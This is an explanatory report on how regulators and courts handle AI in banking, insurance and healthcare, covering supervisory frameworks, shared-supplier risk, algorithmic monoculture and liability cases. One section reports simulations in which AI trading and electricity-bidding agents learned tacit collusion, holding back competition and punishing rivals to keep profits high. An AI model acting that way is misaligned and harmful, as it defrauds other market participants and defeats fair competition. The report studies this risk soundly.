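The April 2026 US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted by the software vendor Cutover. It leaves banks to choose controls for these systems through their own risk management. Regulators planned a separate request for information on AI, according to another vendor, Roval AI. Such a request only gathers opinions, so any standards would come later.

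The OCC framework of November 2026 partly fills the gap. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and suggests rating each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, because a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

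Suppose a bank uses one language model to handle refunds in three ways. The model drafts letters for staff in one branch, recommends refunds for a manager to approve in another, and issues refunds of up to $500 by itself online. The online version should have the strictest controls because, at 2,000 refunds a day, it could pay out $1 million before anyone looked at the daily total. A cap of $20,000 a day would reduce the possible loss by 98%, even if the model were no more accurate.

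The framework also describes what a bank might write down before launching an agent. Morrison Foerster lists what the agent is and isn't for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For riskier agents, the bank may test whether it can stop the agent and keep operating without it.

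Rating by consequence is practical because a bank can usually work out how much money an agent could move, even if nobody can estimate how often it will be wrong. But a bank that relies too heavily on consequence can overlook how hard an agent is to check. If two agents have the same permissions, one whose rules reviewers can read in full is easier to trust than one whose answers they can only sample. The framework partly allows for this, since Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider.

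None of this is binding on banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably study it anyway to learn what an examiner may ask.

### The UK review

Mills also focuses on how much people delegate, and describes five roles they can take. In managing savings, for example, an operator uses AI as a tool, perhaps to calculate interest. A collaborator works out a plan with the AI. A consultant, in Mills's slightly confusing label, gets a recommendation from the AI and makes the decision. An approver authorises a transfer that the AI has prepared, and an observer watches while the AI moves their money within agreed limits.

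Mills finds that the UK's main rules on how firms treat customers and assign responsibility work well in the first three roles but less well in the last two. For example, firms must be able to show that customers understand what they are agreeing to, which becomes difficult when an agent makes thousands of small decisions after the customer has consented once. Payment systems are also designed for a person to approve each payment.

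About a fifth of UK adults, or 11 million, are likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set, according to research reported in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. A bank can test its own agents but can't validate one that a customer brings, so Mills recommends standards that would let firms verify whom an agent acts for, what it may do and whether the customer has withdrawn permission.

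Mills argues that validating a model at a single point in time doesn't always work well for models that drift, invent facts or behave unexpectedly. The review recommends that the FCA expect firms to keep testing systems in operation and to detect when the systems go outside expected limits. The FCA's board and executives will decide which of these proposals to adopt.

### Waiting, or writing rules now

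Mills says nobody should rush to write rules. That caution is reasonable, because new models appear so quickly that a rule prescribing particular tests could be out of date before firms had finished applying it. American Banker argues that rigidly applying the old US guidance to language models left banks unsure how to comply, which slowed careful deployment. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, expects other risk-management practices to support the use of generative AI and agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Regulators also have some time to learn, since few agents can yet trade or make payments.

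The same American Banker article argues for acting sooner. It supports removing guidance that didn't fit but argues that something should replace it, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. Without guidance, the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them. In the UK, Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the FCA's review followed criticism of the regulators by members of parliament.

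Waiting also causes more problems as agents are used more widely. Mills points out that decisions made now about how agents are authorised and identified will shape what firms build, and changing those systems later would be expensive. Agents have little autonomy today largely because firms choose to limit it, and a firm could drop its limits if a competitor gained customers by dropping its own.

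A few basic duties now seem easier to justify than detailed rules. Regulators could require firms to keep a list of their agents and what each may do, log the agents' actions, cap the money or records each can affect, repeat tests after a supplier's update, and show that they can stop an agent quickly. These duties don't depend on how a particular model works, and a firm that already controls its agents well would have little extra to do.

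## What happens when many firms depend on the same suppliers?

A bank can control its own agents well and still get into trouble because its competitors use the same model. Validation examines one firm's model at a time, so it doesn't show how many firms could go wrong together.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the lenders share one model, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so its validation report would be the same.

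Sharing a model can also prevent harm. Suppose each lender wrongly accepts 10% of people who can't afford a loan. Someone in that position who applies to five lenders has a 41% chance of getting a loan from at least one if the lenders' errors are independent, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model.

Firms with a common supplier can fail together in three ways. The supplier's service can stop, its model can make the same error for all of them, or their systems can react so similarly that the firms all sell, or all stop lending, at the same time.

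### Who supplies UK finance

UK financial firms increasingly get their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated high in materiality, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). They supplied 39% of all reported systems, up from 17% in 2022. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so a few firms can change these percentages a lot.

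The suppliers of computing power are more concentrated. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. A bank that uses two of the three adds two relationships to the count, so 79% is not the share of firms that would stop working if one supplier failed.

Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most firms (81%), including some with deep knowledge of their third-party systems, said they relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after a failure, but it gives the bank little information about how a model will perform on its customers.

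Wraight reports that 40% of firms consider critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect them to be one within one to three years.

### When the service stops

An outage at a supplier can become a financial problem within hours. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Oakes explained that an outage may leave a bank unable to make payments or hand over collateral, the assets it pledges against what it owes. The bank may also miss a margin call, a demand for more collateral. Customers who lose confidence may then withdraw their money.

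UK Finance, the industry's trade body, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could also disrupt many firms at once. An AI company that found a dangerous fault in its model might have to choose between leaving the model running and cutting off its customers.

The main argument for large suppliers is that they may be more reliable than anything a small bank could run itself. They can afford spare data centres and specialist security staff. Suppose 20 banks with their own systems each have 20 hours of outages a year, at unrelated times, while a shared supplier has only four:

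| | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Outage per bank, per year | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Total across 20 banks | 400 hours | 80 hours |
| Time when a customer of two banks can use neither | About 3 minutes | 4 hours |

A customer with one account is much better off with the shared supplier, but a customer who opened a second account as a backup is worse off because both accounts now fail together. Banks that borrow from and pay one another are in the second customer's position, so regulators can reasonably worry about a shared supplier even if it has improved every bank's own record.

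The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that common and critical dependencies can make disruption worse. It says advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and are connecting firms through shared technologies and providers. It also finds that the UK financial system has been resilient so far.

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks for the G20 countries, has given a similar warning. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers in August about the risks of the most advanced AI. Bailey asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the two warnings aren't fully independent.

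### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

A shared error is harder to notice than an outage. If a supplier's scores are too low for some customers, a bank that compares itself with competitors may see nothing unusual, because the competitors are using the same wrong scores. Equifax's coding error in 2022 reached every lender that bought the affected scores, so a borrower with a wrong score might not have been helped by applying to another lender.

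*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms take turns to hire one person each from the same pool. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, whereas its own ranking would have added a separate judgement.

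Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can make worse hires overall by using the same ranking of candidates, even if it is more accurate than their own rankings and both firms choose it rationally. Under fairly mild conditions, such a ranking always exists. This can happen only if the shared ranking is modestly better than the firms' own, because a nearly perfect one would lead them to the two best candidates.

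Firms can make the same mistakes even when their models differ. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided how often every model failed the same person by how often this would happen if the models failed independently. In the example of the five lenders, that ratio would be 10,000. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio, but building them on the same foundation model raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the foundation model. Five lenders with different vendors could therefore still refuse the same people if all the vendors trained on the same credit records.

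Even competing companies' products tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial AI services, including three that recognise spoken words. On one set of recordings, the three had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder than others, which would explain part of the gap. When a service improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on cases that both of its competitors had got wrong.

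### Evidence from hiring

The best measurement from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games.

| Positions applied for | Rejected for all of them | Rough figure if decisions were independent |
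|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that every position rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%. People who apply often may choose jobs that are harder to get, so the true gap could be smaller. But when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate, they still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

This doesn't show that the rejections were wrong, because a good model would also reject a weak applicant repeatedly. The comparison was with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where the rejections looked independent. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how often separate employers would agree about applicants who really differ.

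The vendor also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them with every employer. Applying more widely would help, since in a simulation each of 939 applicants was acceptable to at least one of 495 models. But an applicant would have needed to submit about 25 applications to make it very unlikely that all were rejected, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

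*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out whether or not the employers share a model. A shared model changes which ten, and it may be easier to check for discrimination than 90 separate models. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned about monoculture, and the new paper refines that warning.

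Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model leaves more people without an offer if everyone above a fixed score gets one. Lending is closer to this case than hiring is, because a lender with enough money can lend to everyone who passes its threshold. The worry that people will be shut out therefore seems stronger for loans than for jobs, although the best data are about jobs.

### Hospitals

A fault in Epic's sepsis model can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, and a hospital can't easily change its patient-record supplier to get a better alert. One advantage of the shared model was that other hospitals could learn from the test in Michigan.

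A hospital that buys a model from a different vendor may not get an independent assessment of its patients. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that healthcare algorithms disproportionately use data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York. Models from several vendors could all do badly on the kinds of patients those hospitals rarely see.

Doctors also tend to make the same errors as one another. Toups and colleagues compared models and dermatologists on photographs of skin disease and found that the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to be all right or all wrong about the same image. But the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, which was not true of the doctors. A second model may therefore be less useful as a second opinion for patients with darker skin.

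### When traders learn not to compete

Systems can also behave alike without sharing an error. If one lender with a tenth of the market cuts its lending by 20%, total lending falls by 2% at most, and many of the people it refuses can go elsewhere. If ten such lenders all make that cut because the same model gave them the same warning, total lending falls by 20%. Some borrowers who were relying on new credit may then default, which would make the warning look correct.

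In trading, the main worry is that programs will learn not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated AI traders that had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error. Traders that compete hard trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price towards the true value and uses up the profit. The simulated traders learned to trade less heavily and kept their profits above the competitive level, without any agreement, communication or intent.

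Dou and colleagues found two reasons why trading programs avoided aggressive trades. In markets with little random trading and many investors who paid little attention to information about the asset, the programs held back until the price suggested that one of them had traded aggressively. Then they all did, which made it unprofitable to go first. In other markets, the programs lost money on a few aggressive trades through bad luck and stopped trying them.

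Critics doubt that this is collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how the agents would react to a rival, so high profits alone don't prove it. Until a competitor arrives, other investors lose money whether the programs are colluding or have merely learned badly. The difference matters to regulators because a new competitor might take business from programs that had learned badly, but programs that punish aggressive trading could drive it out.

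The simulations are also much simpler than real markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which favours regulation, acknowledges the objection that such results may not last in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders think agents that trade on their own are a long way off.

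Even so, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude and could make assets harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Electricity markets may face a similar risk. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated bidding programs learned to keep their profits above competitive levels, particularly when the network limited how much power could flow. The paper presents this result as a warning rather than conclusive evidence.

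### Overseeing suppliers, and leaving them

Bank regulators traditionally supervise banks and leave them to supervise their own suppliers. That works poorly when one supplier serves thousands of firms, because no single customer can see the total risk or do much to reduce it.

The UK Treasury can now designate "critical third parties", whose services regulators can then oversee directly. Wraight reports that it has designated four companies, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, and that oversight was due to begin in July 2026. The regime concerns the resilience of their services, and banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have not been designated, though banks can buy AI models through some of the companies that have. UK Finance says the Bank of England also expects resilience from important suppliers that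 have not been designated.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate critical technology suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. It also requires financial firms to have exit plans for services that support their critical or important functions.

An exit plan sets out how a firm would move to another supplier or do without one. A bank that uses a language-model assistant would need its own copy of the assistant's instructions, data and test questions, and a second model that had already passed those tests. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so a bank can't be sure it is able to switch until it has tried.

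A simpler substitute may be safer. A lender that buys a boosted-tree model could keep an older logistic regression running on its own computers. If the supplier had an outage, the lender's predictions would be slightly less accurate, but it could keep lending.

A second supplier protects a firm better against an outage than against a shared error. If both suppliers trained their models on similar data, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. If both rent computers from the same cloud company, an outage there may stop both. Adding suppliers also wouldn't prevent the behaviour in the trading simulations, because it arose among programs that learned separately.

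Exit plans can also fail because firms make them separately. Suppose three suppliers each serve a third of the market. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each must handle 50% more work, probably at a few hours' notice. Every bank could pass a test of its own plan when no other bank is switching, and still find in a real failure that its backup supplier has no spare capacity. Regulators could check for this in advance by collecting the plans, adding up the demand on each backup supplier and running a test in which many banks switch at once.

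## Who answers for the harm when a model is wrong?

A shared model can harm thousands of people at once, but each of them starts with a single decision and may not know that a model had any part in it. Suppose a lender refuses a borrower who would have repaid, because a credit bureau's model scored her too low. Elsewhere, a radiologist using AI software misses a patient's cancer. Several people and organisations might have to answer for these mistakes:

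| | Refused loan | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | May have to explain the score or correct its data | May owe compensation if the software was defective |
| Firm using the model | Must give reasons and obey discrimination law | May owe compensation if it chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly |
| Professional | Seldom answers personally | May be negligent if a competent doctor would have found the cancer |
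| Named executive | In the UK, may face a penalty from a regulator | Seldom answers personally |
| Regulator | Can punish the lender | Can seek a recall or restrict sales |

Many of these routes don't compensate the person who was harmed. For example, a regulator can fine a lender and make it change its model, while the borrower it wrongly refused still has no loan.

### A wrong prediction isn't enough

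If a lender refuses applicants with an estimated 13% risk of default, and the estimate is correct, 87 of every 100 would have repaid. A refused applicant therefore can't win a case just by showing that she would have repaid. She has to show something more, such as that the lender relied on false information, discriminated unlawfully or gave her the wrong reasons.

The patient usually has to prove that someone's carelessness or a defect in the software caused the harm. Software with 80% sensitivity misses one cancer in five even when it works as advertised, so a single miss is weak evidence of either. The patient may need to know which version the hospital used, what threshold it chose, and what the radiologist saw before deciding.

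A claim can fail even when the mistake is obvious, if the claimant can't prove that the mistake caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott*, a 2005 English case that did not involve AI, a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. If a model's error did the same to 100 patients, about 17 would lose a cure, but none could prove it under that rule. Some US states, however, allow claims for a lost chance.

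### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require US lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Lenders must give the specific reasons that mattered most, so telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough.

The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explained in two circulars how this applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they can't use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned them against picking the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

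The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the duty to give specific reasons, but lenders lost the bureau's clearest statement that a complicated model is no excuse, and they may reasonably expect less enforcement.

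In Europe, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. The EU Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could attribute the decision to a lender that could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

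In February 2025, the court said more about what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how her data had led to the result. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company says the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

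### Does an explanation help anyone contest a score?

An explanation helps most when the data are wrong. If a lender cites a missed payment in March and the borrower's bank statement shows that she paid, she can get the record corrected and apply again.

If the data are right, an applicant may learn from some kinds of explanation what to change. In the earlier credit model example, the applicant's risk was 13.0%, just above the lender's threshold of 11.8%. Her missed payment added 0.7 to her total and her heavy debts added 0.4, so the missed payment was the main reason for the refusal. She can't undo the missed payment, but if debt's contribution to the total is proportional to its size, paying off a third of her debts would lower her risk to 11.6% and she would get the loan. A US notice could leave out the effect of reducing her debts, whereas the kind of explanation the EU court suggested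 would include it.

Neither kind of explanation helps her much in arguing that the model is bad. She can't tell from her own file whether a missed payment should count for 0.7 or 0.3, because that depends on thousands of other borrowers. She also can't detect discrimination that shows up only when someone compares groups. The women whom the online lender overcharged got their loans, so they had no refusal to question. Individual explanations are useful for correcting records, but a regulator or researcher with access to all the decisions has to judge the model itself.

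### Earnest and the drop-down menu

Such an investigation led to a July 2025 settlement with Earnest, a US student-loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office summarises the allegations in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied them and admitted nothing, and no court has ruled on them.

The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to the state, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. People had chosen that model's inputs and weights, so it was not a learned model in the usual sense, although news of the settlement focused on AI. The state said a later model was designed at least partly to copy the earlier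 decisions.

The settlement, Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how staff allegedly chose the reasons for refusal notices from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors the models used, including the college's default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how it had decided.

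Earnest agreed to test its lending models for discrimination every year, stop using the college default rate, and check that the reasons on every notice are accurate. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, and it must keep each application's inputs, prediction and outcome, which a refused applicant's lawyer would want.

The applicants may get nothing from the $2.5 million, because the attorney general can give it to consumers or to the state's general fund. The settlement doesn't stop them from suing Earnest, but each would first have to find out that the notice was wrong.

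### Discrimination without intent

Part of the Massachusetts case relied on disparate impact, the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without adequate justification. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the bureau will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

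This matters more for models than for loan officers, because a loan officer may reveal a prejudice in an email, while a learned model usually doesn't use race and has no intentions to uncover. Supporters of the change argue that the Act bans treating people differently, not unequal results, and that lenders worried about their statistics might start taking race into account. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

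Lenders would be unwise to stop testing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law that covers home loans. States can also use their own laws. But Massachusetts based some of its claims against Earnest on the federal Act, so similar claims may now be harder to win.

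### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the US insurer UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. After a serious illness or injury, each had sought cover for further care, often in a nursing home, and UnitedHealth had refused or ended that cover.

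The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care they will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to decide what to cover, and that employees who departed from its estimates risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth's health services business, Optum, says the tool only helps inform families and care providers, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. No court has decided who is right.

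The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims depend on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. Without that promise, the court might have dismissed these claims too.

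The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing a four-stage appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that nobody could reach a court. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

A later ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), shows what people in this position need to find out. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, what savings the company expected, how it rewarded and disciplined relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board said. It doesn't have to provide the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because the case is about who made the decisions. The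 plaintiffs could therefore win without establishing how accurate the tool is.

The best-known figure in the case is the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes a social media post that turned this into a "90% error rate". An error rate would have to count all refusals, including those nobody appealed. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but only 1.8% of the refusals have been shown to be wrong, and nobody has checked the other 980. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the appealed refusals may not be typical of the rest.

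The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the increase came from the tool or from other changes UnitedHealth made.

The case is still some way from trial. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) extended one deadline in September and asked for proposals to extend others, so both dates may slip. That month, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and said the case was unsuitable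 for a class action.

### Who the newer rules make responsible

These cases rely on laws written before anyone used such models. Newer rules assign responsibility more directly, but most of them don't give the injured person a claim:

| Rule | Who answers | When it applies | Compensation for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not under the Act itself |
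| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Yes, for certain kinds of harm |
| UK senior managers regime | Named executives | Now | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users | January 2027, unless delayed | No |

The EU AI Act classifies several uses in these sectors as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and acting as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply. The credit category excludes models that detect financial fraud.

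Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy. Organisations that use them must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep the logs. Some, including public bodies and lenders, must also assess the effects on people's rights.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July, described by the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay was meant to allow the necessary technical standards to be ready first. That is fair to companies, which can't comply with unfinished standards, but it leaves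 people without these protections for at least another 16 months.

The EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives the patient more help. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

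The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. But a hospital that substantially modifies the software may count as the manufacturer, and this could apply to hospitals that retrain models on their own patients' data.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it won't help the refused borrower. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

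Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can punish them if it shows that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a disastrous move to a new computer system. He had not made sure that the bank properly supervised its supplier. The case didn't involve machine learning, but an executive who accepts a vendor's assurances about a credit model could be in a similar position.

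In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with one that imposes lighter duties. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

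Under Colorado's rewritten AI law, a company will have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. People can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But the privacy group EPIC points out that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. A person who never gets an explanation can complain to the state but can't sue under the law.

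### Developers or users?

The argument for holding users responsible is that they control how the model is used. A hospital chooses the threshold for alerts, decides who sees them and knows how many staff are on duty. Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems, and no developer could have chosen them without local data.

But the developer knows how it built the model and can fix a fault for everyone. If 100 hospitals each run a proper test that costs $200,000, they spend $20 million to learn much the same thing. Many would skip the test. A small hospital may have little power to negotiate over a contract that limits the supplier's liability, and may never see the training data.

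It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility by the kind of mistake. The developer should answer for a wrong label, data leakage or a faulty update, and the hospital for a badly chosen threshold or alerts that nobody reads. The patient shouldn't have to work out which mistake caused the harm before claiming. One solution is to let the patient recover the full amount from either one. The developer and the hospital can then use their logs to settle how much each should pay.

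At present, much of the pressure falls on the professional. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had followed an AI's advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. Doctors who rejected an AI's advice to give unusual care got no similar protection.

In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 1,300 US adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the missed brain bleed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. The participants read short summaries individually, so juries that hear experts argue could decide differently. But a radiologist who knows of such results has a reason to follow up every alarm, even if most are false.

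Some evidence suggests that liability can make doctors more cautious without improving care. Frakes and Gruber compared patients at US military hospitals, where active-duty personnel couldn't sue for malpractice but their families could. Patients who couldn't sue got about 5% less intensive treatment and had no measurably worse results. But doctors also have professional standards and reputations to protect, so a software company that never meets the patient may respond more strongly to the threat of a lawsuit.

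Heavier liability can also keep useful products off the market. Galasso and Luo found that when US suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a surge in liability risk in the 1990s, new inventions in those implants fell sharply, even though the plastics were only one component. A company that sells a general-purpose language model might likewise refuse to supply hospitals if it were liable for everything they built with the model.

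Fear of driving firms away also shaped Colorado's law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies said the 2024 version would lead them to avoid the state. These warnings are weaker evidence than the implant study, because the companies had an interest in making them and that version never took effect.

Record-keeping duties seem the least likely to discourage the use of helpful tools. Storing a model's version, inputs, output and threshold with each decision costs little compared with building the model. The refused borrower and the patient could then find out what happened. A careful developer or hospital could use the same records to show it was not at fault.
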